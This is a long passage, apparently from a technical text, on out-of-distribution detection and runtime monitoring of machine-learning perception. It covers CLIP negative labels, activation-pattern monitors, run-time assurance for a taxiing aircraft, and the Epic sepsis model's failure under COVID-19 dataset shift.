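The best-known image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. A developer can build a classifier without further training on example images by writing a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class. CLIP measures the similarity between the image's vector and each phrase's vector, and softmax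 turns the similarities into probabilities.

A developer can also add phrases for things that are not classes. A method called NegLabel takes thousands of such negative labels from a dictionary and calculates the share of the total similarity that goes to the known classes:

familiar share = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / [Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)]

Here t_c is the phrase for class c, n_m is a negative label, and a(x, t) = exp(similarity / T) with a small constant T, such as 0.01. A low familiar share raises an alarm. If a picture of a dog has a value of 10 for "cat", 1 each for "plane" and "truck", and 48 for the negative label "dog", the familiar share is 12 / 60, or 20%. Having "dog" on the list makes the confident error from the earlier table easy to detect.

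The choice of words strongly affects the results. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several CLIP-based methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test. A softmax score over the class names alone had an AUROC of 60.1% for near-OOD images and 84.8% for far-OOD ones. NegLabel reached 75.2% and 94.9%, and their own method, InterNeg, reached 82.2% and 96.7%. InterNeg selects negative labels by comparing candidates with sample images of each class instead of with the class names, and it keeps adding new labels based on images it has confidently flagged during use.

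This is a smaller advance than it may seem. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.2% and 96.1% by combining ASH with a ResNet-50 trained on artificially varied images. InterNeg's advantage is that it needs no training on ImageNet. But CLIP has probably learned about many of the "unfamiliar" objects from its training captions, so they are missing from the list of classes but not new to the model. InterNeg also changes as it runs, so a supervisor who tests it before launch will be relying on a somewhat different detector a month later.

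In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a harder test that uses unfamiliar images found in ImageNet-1K's own test set. Human labellers had given every image in that set one of the 1,000 labels, sometimes wrongly. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a different kind of fish. The researchers reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project couldn't assign to a class, and confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes. These images closely resemble the known classes, since they had fooled people. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different style of photography.

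The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it missed. They used a strong classifier with 91.5% accuracy and picked the best of 21 detectors for each collection after seeing the results. The best detectors missed 1% of iNaturalist's plants, 17% of NINCO, 33% of SSB-hard and 65% of the new images, although the best AUROC on the new images was still 84%.

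Mahalanobis distance was the weakest score in the 2023 table, but versions of it that first scale the features to length one detected the new images best for six of the eight classifiers, including a ResNet-50. This is another reason to treat the 2023 ranking as provisional.

Image-text models did better, but the best combination still missed 51% of the new images. It used negative labels from a language model, which had listed 20 close relatives of each known class. If one image in 200 were unfamiliar, as in the scan reader example, fewer than 5% of this detector's alarms would be justified. Rozumnyi and colleagues then gave the same model the correct names of the unfamiliar objects as negative labels, and the share missed fell to 6%. The model could evidently tell the objects apart once it had their names. In practice nobody can supply a complete list of such names, because the detector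 is meant to catch what the developers did not expect.

### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Better scores may not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that it is a mistake to base OOD detection on a classifier trained only on familiar images. Such a classifier learns what separates its classes from each other, but need not learn what separates them all from everything else. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

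In their simplest test, which resembles the invented example above, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on planes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it classified them with 95% accuracy. They then added pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The features the classifier had learned for telling cats from trucks were not enough to tell cats from dogs.

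Three classes are an extreme case, since a network that has to distinguish many animals needs more detailed features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K. To estimate the best result that any score based on the features could achieve, they first trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even this classifier made errors on difficult collections. With features from DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points short of 100%. A more flexible classifier might do better, so this result is only an estimate of the limit.

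A larger part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance from only the most informative combinations of features, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. However, the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so developers who do not know which unfamiliar images will appear cannot know which features to use. Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiment with the correct names supports this diagnosis, because the model contained the information but a detector needed advance knowledge of the unfamiliar images to use it.

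Logit-based scores failed in two ways. First, the classifier is rightly unsure about ambiguous familiar images, such as those that show objects from several classes. When all the familiar images were ambiguous, the scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, some unfamiliar images produce confident outputs. The scores detected pictures of striped textures about as well as random scores would. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

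Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points, because the training had encouraged uncertainty too widely.
- Combining scores from logits and features helped with some networks and collections, but not consistently.
- Bayesian methods, which estimate how unsure a network is about its own parameters, became less useful with more training data. As data accumulate, the network grows sure of its parameters, but unfamiliar inputs do not disappear.
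- A separate class for "anything else" worked only when its examples resembled the later surprises. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

They recommend pretraining on many classes, which helps but does not remove the problem. They also call for new methods that directly estimate how likely an input is to come from a different distribution.

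### Novelty or likely errors

One answer to this argument, which Guérin and colleagues support, is that a supervisor needs warnings of likely errors more than warnings of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax score for detecting both misclassified and unfamiliar images. On this view, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label. If a classifier gives two labels similar probabilities for an ordinary photograph, the benchmark counts an alarm as false, but the alarm may still be useful to a supervisor.

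One of Li and colleagues' own tests can be read this way. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. At a false alarm rate of 5%, uncertainty scores failed to flag over 95% of the new pairs, no better than random alarms. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so if the model still judged the pairs correctly, the missed alarms did the supervisor no harm.

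But the answer fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. A dog that it labels "cat" with 99.7% confidence is both unfamiliar and misclassified, and a supervisor would want to know about it on either view. Uncertainty scores are therefore reasonable for finding borderline cases, but poor as the only defence against new kinds of input. Researchers can measure the two abilities separately. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks, does part of this by calculating detection performance separately for familiar images that the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong.

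### Why density models fail too

Another approach models the familiar data directly, without a classifier. A density model learns a function p(x) that is high where training images are common and low where they are rare, so a low value should indicate an unfamiliar image. But Li and colleagues report that several research groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that such models can assign higher values to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

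One reason is that the density of familiar data is only half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

and a model of the training data says nothing about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width (a standard deviation of 1) centred on 2. A perfect density model gives low values to numbers far from 0 in either direction. It raises alarms at −2 as readily as at 2, although a number near −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC works out at 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives ever lower values towards the right and reaches 92.1%, the best possible result. The worse description of the data makes the better detector.

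The same thing happened with real images. As Li and colleagues made a density model of ResNet-50 features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Models that fitted celebrity faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, also failed to detect unfamiliar images.

An image can also have high density without being typical. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image has every value at 0, which is a uniform grey. Almost all images drawn from this distribution lie about 32 units away from that point, because there is far more space at that distance. A detector that flags low-density images would therefore accept the grey image, even though it would never appear in the training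 data. Detectors can test for typicality instead, but researchers define it in several ways, and Li and colleagues point out that the choice between definitions can be arbitrary.

### What can be proved

Learning theory addresses whether any method could work in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar and an unfamiliar distribution. An algorithm A receives n familiar examples S and no unfamiliar ones, and produces a rule that classifies familiar inputs and rejects the others. OOD detection is learnable if one algorithm satisfies

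E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

in every situation. R is the error rate, or more generally the average penalty for errors, and inf_h R(h) is the lowest value that any available rule can achieve. In words, with enough familiar examples the algorithm must come as close as desired to the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar images well in every situation if the situations are unrestricted. For example, two situations can have the same training photographs of cats. In the first, the unfamiliar images look nothing like cats. In the second, most inputs are photographs of lifelike cat statues that cannot be told apart from the training images. The best rule accepts cat-like images in the first situation and rejects them in the second. The algorithm produces the same rule in both because its training data is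 identical, so it must do badly in at least one.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, a lack of overlap is enough to make detection learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. They also identify conditions that make detection learnable, including when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

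Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They ask only whether an algorithm eventually succeeds in each situation, even if no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them, and treat a fixed number as a stronger requirement. Their main results are:

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Eventually learnable? | With a fixed number of examples? |
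|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities is suitably smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

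The first row disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and without further assumptions the inputs in a gap may be familiar or unfamiliar. This problem is solved if unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance d from familiar ones, because the algorithm can then safely accept everything within d of a training example and reject the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of d. The number of examples needed to cover the familiar region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be of little use for raw images.

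Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the test collections happen to have favourable properties such as this separation. This would also help explain why near-OOD images are harder. The features of the plane, cat and truck classifier, for example, did not separate the dogs from the cats in this way. A hospital or manufacturer that relies on the guarantee would have to know how far its training data is from inputs that nobody has collected yet.

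## Monitors in vehicles: a road-sign classifier and a taxiing aircraft

The OpenOOD tests end once a detector has scored each image. In a moving vehicle, an alarm also has to come early enough for a person or a machine to respond, and a safe response has to exist. Researchers working on a road-sign classifier built an alarm from the network's internal state, and a project on a taxiing aircraft built both an alarm and a response.

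### Recording which neurons switch on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, wanted to warn of decisions that have no close precedent in the training data. Feature-distance scores such as Mahalanobis distance use the exact values of a network's features. This monitor records only whether each neuron is on or off. It relies on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns all others into zero:

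ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The monitor reads a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features instead of individual pixels. It records a 1 for each neuron whose output is above zero and a 0 for the rest. The resulting string of ones and zeros is the image's activation pattern.

Developers build the monitor after they have finished training the network:

1. They run all the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
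2. They store the patterns of these images in a separate set for each class.
3. They widen each set by adding every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.
4. In use, the monitor compares each new pattern with the set for the class that the network has chosen, and raises an alarm if the pattern is not there.

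Suppose the monitor covers three neurons, which gives eight possible patterns, and every correctly classified stop sign in the training data produced the pattern 001.

| Distance allowed | Accepted as a stop sign | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | the other seven |
| 1 | 001, 000, 011, 101 | 010, 100, 110, 111 |
| 2 | all except 110 | 110 |
| 3 | all eight | none |

If a new image produces the values 0.7, 0 and 2.4, its pattern is 101. The monitor raises an alarm if the allowed distance is 0 but not if it is 1. At a distance of 3, it accepts every pattern and is useless. Real monitors cover more neurons, so increasing the allowed distance has a less drastic effect. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and allowing a distance of 2 adds only 820 patterns for each stored one.

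Cheng and colleagues store the sets as binary decision diagrams, branching structures that represent many patterns compactly. The time to check a pattern grows only linearly with the number of neurons. In practice the diagrams can handle about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the developers select the neurons that most influence the output. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), later researchers dropped the diagrams and used graphics processors to compare a new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel.

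### Fewer alarms, but more missed errors

The allowed distance works like the threshold of an OOD score. Developers choose it by running the monitor on labelled images that they did not use for training and widening the sets until alarms often coincide with errors. Cheng and colleagues first did this for a handwritten-digit classifier, monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. The classifier got 1.19% of the images wrong.

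| Distance allowed | Alarms per 10,000 images | Of these, wrong outputs | Alarm precision | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.66% | 16% |

At a distance of 2, the monitor flags 0.6% of images. Nearly a third of those are misclassified, compared with about one in 84 of all images, so an alarm is good evidence of a problem. But the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. A supervisor could use it to find some outputs worth checking, but should not treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that an output is correct. Setting the distance to 0 would catch more than two thirds of the errors, but would raise almost 13 times as many alarms.

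The second test used a benchmark of German road signs with 43 classes. Cheng and colleagues built the monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. With no widening, the monitor flagged 32.92% of images, and 10.13% of those were misclassified. When widened to a distance of 3, it flagged 4.58%, and 54.54% of those were misclassified.

These figures do not give a detection rate, because the network's 3.27% error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, whereas the monitor checks only images that the network classifies as stop signs. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, which may be the more dangerous error, the monitor does not check the image. The precision of 54.54% is also uncertain. The percentages at all four distances tested fit a sample of 240 images, in which six of 11 alarms would have been network errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of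 23% to 83%.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise a guarantee that statistical detectors lack. Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced the same pattern or one within the allowed distance. They argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify, because a probability measured on test data may not hold on real roads. However, an alarm doesn't mean that the output is wrong, and about two thirds of the alarms on digits at a distance of 2 were for correct outputs. The monitor can also miss an unfamiliar object if it produces a familiar pattern, just as the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

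### False alarms on a laboratory track

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors of this kind on a laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to plan a vehicle's path. Moving from a benchmark to a physical vehicle created a new difficulty, because tiny changes in daylight could switch a neuron on or off and trigger an alarm when nothing unusual had happened. Cheng considered a false alarm rate of, say, 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

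The remedy was to calculate, for every training image, how far small disturbances could move each neuron's value. If a neuron has a value of 0.1 but a permitted disturbance could move it anywhere between −0.2 and 0.4, the monitor accepts both on and off for that neuron. An input within the permitted disturbance of a training image therefore cannot raise an alarm. In the best case, this reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they gave few warnings of any kind.

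Even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% can be high for a car. A camera system that processes ten images a second would raise a false alarm every 80 seconds on average, compared with every 16 seconds at the original rate. The alarms would probably come in clusters, because successive images are similar, but a driver could not take over the car that often. Whether the rate is tolerable depends on what the car does after an alarm, which neither study tested.

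### Run-time assurance for a taxiing aircraft

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), found that most research on monitoring machine learning deals with raising an alarm and not with what happens afterwards. One project went further, with an experimental Boeing system known as TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the painted centreline, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer.

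Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched automatically for simulated conditions in which the network would fail. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They then retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure and improved its overall performance. This sort of testing cannot show that no failures remain.

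Neural networks are hard to certify under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, which requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements describe and nothing else. For ordinary software, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all of it. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, so running every line of its code reveals little about how it will respond to a new image.

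*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) proposed leaving the network unproven and limiting the harm it can do. This approach, called run-time assurance, has four parts. An untrusted controller does the normal work, monitors check whether the system is still within safe limits, a decision rule determines when to intervene, and a trusted fallback then takes over. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the other three parts should keep it from endangering the aircraft.

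The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller runs most of the time, backed up by a simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A 2017 standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, applies the same principle to any function too complex for the usual checks. Cofer also describes a practical incentive. If regulators accept the monitors and architecture, a manufacturer might be able to improve the complex function later without having the whole aircraft recertified.

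### Measuring the aircraft's position

The activation-pattern monitor checks a network's internal state. Three of the four monitors in Cofer's system instead estimate the aircraft's position using its cross-track error, the sideways distance from the centreline.

This avoids much of the difficulty of judging a network from the inside. As Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain, a running perception system normally has no correct answer to check its output against. If a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car may have no other record that the pedestrian exists. On a runway, other instruments can measure the relevant quantity. The monitors only have to detect that the aircraft is leaving the safe area, without determining whether an image is unfamiliar or why the network is wrong.

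The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS to track sideways movement. Small errors add up too: a constant error of 0.05 metres per second becomes 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. A second monitor therefore finds the painted line with traditional edge and pattern detection. It corrects the GPS estimate, and replaces it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If both fail, a third monitor calculates the position from measured acceleration. This estimate deteriorates faster, because a constant error e in the acceleration produces a position error of

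½ × e × t²

after t seconds. An error of only 0.01 metres per second squared amounts to 4.5 metres after 30 seconds. Using different instruments also protects against shared failures, since a dirty camera lens could defeat both the network and the line detector.

The fourth monitor is an OOD detector for the network's input. It helps decide when the system can recover from a temporary intervention, while the position monitors provide the main protection. Missing an unfamiliar image is therefore less serious than it would be if the OOD detector were the only defence.

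Another component selects the position estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to the decision rule, which commands the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. Cofer's team generated both components from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software follows them. The proofs do not show that the specified limits are sensible or that the sensors are accurate.

### Slowing down before stopping

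The decision rule considers the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked. The distance covered before a vehicle stops is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes work and a the deceleration. Suppose an aircraft moves at 10 metres per second, the delay is one second and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared. It needs 35 metres to stop. If it is pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, it will drift about 6 metres sideways over that distance, so the halt command must come at least 6 metres before the limit. At half the speed it needs about 11 metres to stop and drifts only 2 metres.

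Slowing down therefore gives the system more room, and more time for the network to improve its estimate or for the monitors' uncertainty to shrink. This is meant to avoid unnecessary stops, because a stationary aircraft on an active runway can itself be a hazard.

Cofer deliberately used poorly trained networks to produce unsafe behaviour. The first was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The second was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft based on its predicted cross-track error. Collins Aerospace, the avionics company where Cofer works, says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. These runs show that the architecture can limit the effects of a known defect, but not how reliably, because Cofer's presentation gives no rate for missed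 departures or unnecessary stops.

The project belonged to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which tested tools from several teams in a simulator and on a small aircraft. In the live exercise, the tools detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). This test required a different kind of monitor, because an aircraft on the centreline can still be about to hit something. When the testers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. The programme's manager said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technologies.

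A larger evaluation would run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and record both the accidents prevented and the time lost. Ferreira and colleagues recommend measuring both because an aircraft could stay safe by never moving, or avoid needless stops by having no monitor. They also report that tests in a running simulation have revealed safety violations that tests of the network alone missed. Errors also differ greatly in their consequences, since missing a pedestrian can be fatal but mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives.

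### Should a person or a machine respond?

Any response has to satisfy a simple condition:

time to detect + time to react + time to act < time until harm

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car whose camera system processes ten images a second travels 3.6 metres between images. If the monitor requires three alarms in a row, to filter out false ones, the car travels about 11 metres before the driver is warned. If a distracted driver then needs five seconds to understand the situation and take over, the car covers another 180 metres before the driver begins to brake.

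*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, it would have reached sea level in less than nine more. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an audible warning, so only an automatic recovery can work in such a case.

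A machine is the better choice when time is short and engineers can define a safe action in advance. But it will also act on every false alarm, and sudden braking can cause an accident. Whether it should act depends on the precision of the alarm and on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the alarm is justified, responding is worthwhile when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × harm from a needless response

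With the digit monitor's precision of 31.66%, responding to a warning is worthwhile only if a justified response avoids more than 2.2 times the harm that a needless one causes. Slowing a taxiing aircraft usually meets this condition easily, but braking hard on a busy motorway may not. A system can therefore take a mild action on weak evidence and keep the drastic one for strong evidence, much as with the slow and halt commands.

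People are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped aircraft should continue after its camera has failed. They can also supervise the monitors over longer periods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could treat frequent unfamiliar patterns as a sign that the network needs updating, and a vehicle can store the images that raised alarms for later labelling and retraining. The supervisor then no longer controls individual interventions, but is responsible for the limits, the fallback and the record of alarms. This division of work would suit the cases where the EU draft standard calls real-time intervention infeasible.

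### When no safe fallback exists

Simplex requires a controller that is simpler than the network but can still keep the vehicle safe. For a taxiing aircraft, stopping is usually enough. A self-driving car is harder, because even a basic controller needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and often only another neural network can provide them. Ferreira and colleagues found that systems that depend on vision usually hand control back to a human driver or apply emergency braking. Handing back control can be dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway. They consider designing better recovery procedures an important and neglected problem.

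The survey describes several partial remedies. A system can switch to a backup sensor, remove fog or noise from an image and classify it again, or look more closely with a higher-resolution camera. It might also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it cannot tell a car from a truck, which may be enough to keep a safe distance. These remedies suit poor images of known objects. They do not help much with an object outside the network's classes, because the network has no correct label for it, however clear the picture. Ferreira and colleagues advise against making the response to such objects depend on a better prediction.

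A fallback may also be available for only part of an operation. Cofer listed the choices between landing and going around, and between taking off and rejecting the take-off, as later problems for the programme. An aircraft can abandon a take-off safely only until it is too fast to stop on the remaining runway. After that, an alarm that would have been useful a few seconds earlier may lead the crew or the system to brake when that is the more dangerous action. The decision rule has to depend on the phase of the operation as well as the alarm.

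Cofer also questioned whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. In the taxiing case they largely could, because GPS, a painted line and brakes are well understood. But if a monitor needs its own neural network to recognise a hazard, its developers face the original certification problem again. A second network may still catch errors, as the five models did for the commercial bleed detector, but it isn't the simple, verified safeguard that Simplex depends on.

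### Aviation guidance on operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for systems like these. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the section of the AI Act that includes Article 14 on human oversight. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its replies, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, developers work from EASA's guidance.

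A central concept in certification guidance is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, explain that the guidance requires environmental conditions to be monitored during operation and checked to ensure they match the training distribution. The domain might specify an altitude range, lighting, permitted weather, a geographical boundary or hours of operation, such as 10 am to 2 pm.

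Such checks can be very simple. A clock alone would have kept the network trained on morning images from steering at four in the afternoon, before the aircraft had moved. A limit stated in advance is also easier for a supervisor to understand than an OOD score. But the developers have to think of each relevant condition. If nobody lists reflections from a wet runway, the system can satisfy every limit and still receive images unlike its training data. This is a reason to combine checks on operating conditions with monitors that analyze images or consequences, as Dario and colleagues do in their landing example.

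Training data can also miss combinations of conditions. A low sun and a wet runway may each be common in the data but never occur together. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, note that current EASA guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain. Ten conditions with five levels each already produce 9.8 million combinations. Developers can narrow the domain to make this manageable, but the system is then available less often and the fallback has to take over more.

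*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a check on the outputs of a network used for landing. The network detects features of the runway in a camera image and estimates how uncertain each detection is. The system then applies a method originally developed to find faulty GPS signals. Since the shape of the runway is known, the detected features should match the view from some possible aircraft position, and the system flags predictions that do not. A feature six pixels from its expected place is suspicious if the typical error is two pixels, but ordinary if it is ten. If the network overstates its uncertainty, the check could therefore miss its errors.

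In 2025, a single-engine Cessna taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA facility in California while its pilots kept their hands largely off the controls and engineers sent digital commands from a trailer, according to Boeing (2025). Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated its machine-learning taxi and runway safety systems in a joint project with EASA to work out what regulators should require.

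The pilots in such a trial are an extra fallback that future systems may lack. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its guidance from systems that assist or cooperate with people to a third level, advanced automation. Ryan reports that the agency expects the human user at this level may be in a remote location or not present during the operation. In that case, no one on board could take control, and a remote supervisor would depend on a communication link that can be slow or fail. The aircraft would need an automatic fallback for every phase in which its monitors might raise an alarm.

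## A hospital sepsis alert when the patients changed

The monitors on the taxiing aircraft had seconds to detect a failure, but a hospital system can go wrong over several weeks because the patients change, even if no single patient looks unusual. This happened at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020. Its staff used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program built into the electronic records, to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In April, a few weeks after the first patients with COVID-19 arrived, the hospital switched the alerts off.

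### Nurses noticed first

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's alert threshold was 6. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, the head of the hospital's committee on clinical AI, who said nurses reported that alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable". The committee then took the model out of use.

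Singh and his co-authors describe the decision in a letter to a medical journal. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever no longer indicated the same risk of bacterial sepsis. Neither account mentions an automatic drift detector. The hospital learned of the problem from people whose workload had grown, and it had a committee with the authority to act on their complaints.

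In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the complaints against alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, allowed at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
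|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Between the first row and the fifth, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. That alone would have raised alerts to about 14% of patients (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model misclassifying COVID-19 as bacterial sepsis, or from both.

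Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot use their counts to distinguish between these explanations. The claim that the meaning of a fever had changed rests on the clinical judgement in Finlayson and colleagues' letter. Pausing the alerts could be reasonable in either case, because even correct alerts are a burden when staff cannot respond to them, and many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

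The model had also been weak before the pandemic. It had an AUROC of 63% on Michigan admissions from December 2018 to October 2019 (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, as Singh explains in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A later analysis found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before doctors had begun tests or treatment, so some of its apparent accuracy had come from the doctors' own suspicions (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). Drift monitoring would not have revealed any of this, because it compares a system's present with its past, and a system can perform poorly without changing.

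### One case or a stream of cases

An OOD score describes a single input, whereas drift detection compares two groups of cases, such as last month's patients and this month's. A 60-year-old with a fever and a fast pulse should not trigger an OOD alarm, because the training data contains many similar patients. But if the share of such patients rises from one in ten to one in three, the population has changed.

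Conversely, one knee scan among 10,000 head scans should trigger an OOD alarm, but it barely affects the day's averages. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly*, an influential comparison of drift tests, that their approach cannot determine whether a particular case is OOD. They also found drift hard to detect when only 10% of the new cases had changed, and suggest that outlier detection may work better then.

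### Inputs, outcome rates and the relation between them

Let x stand for what the model knows about a patient and y for whether the patient has sepsis. Three things can change:

| Change | Symbol | Example | Visible without outcome labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
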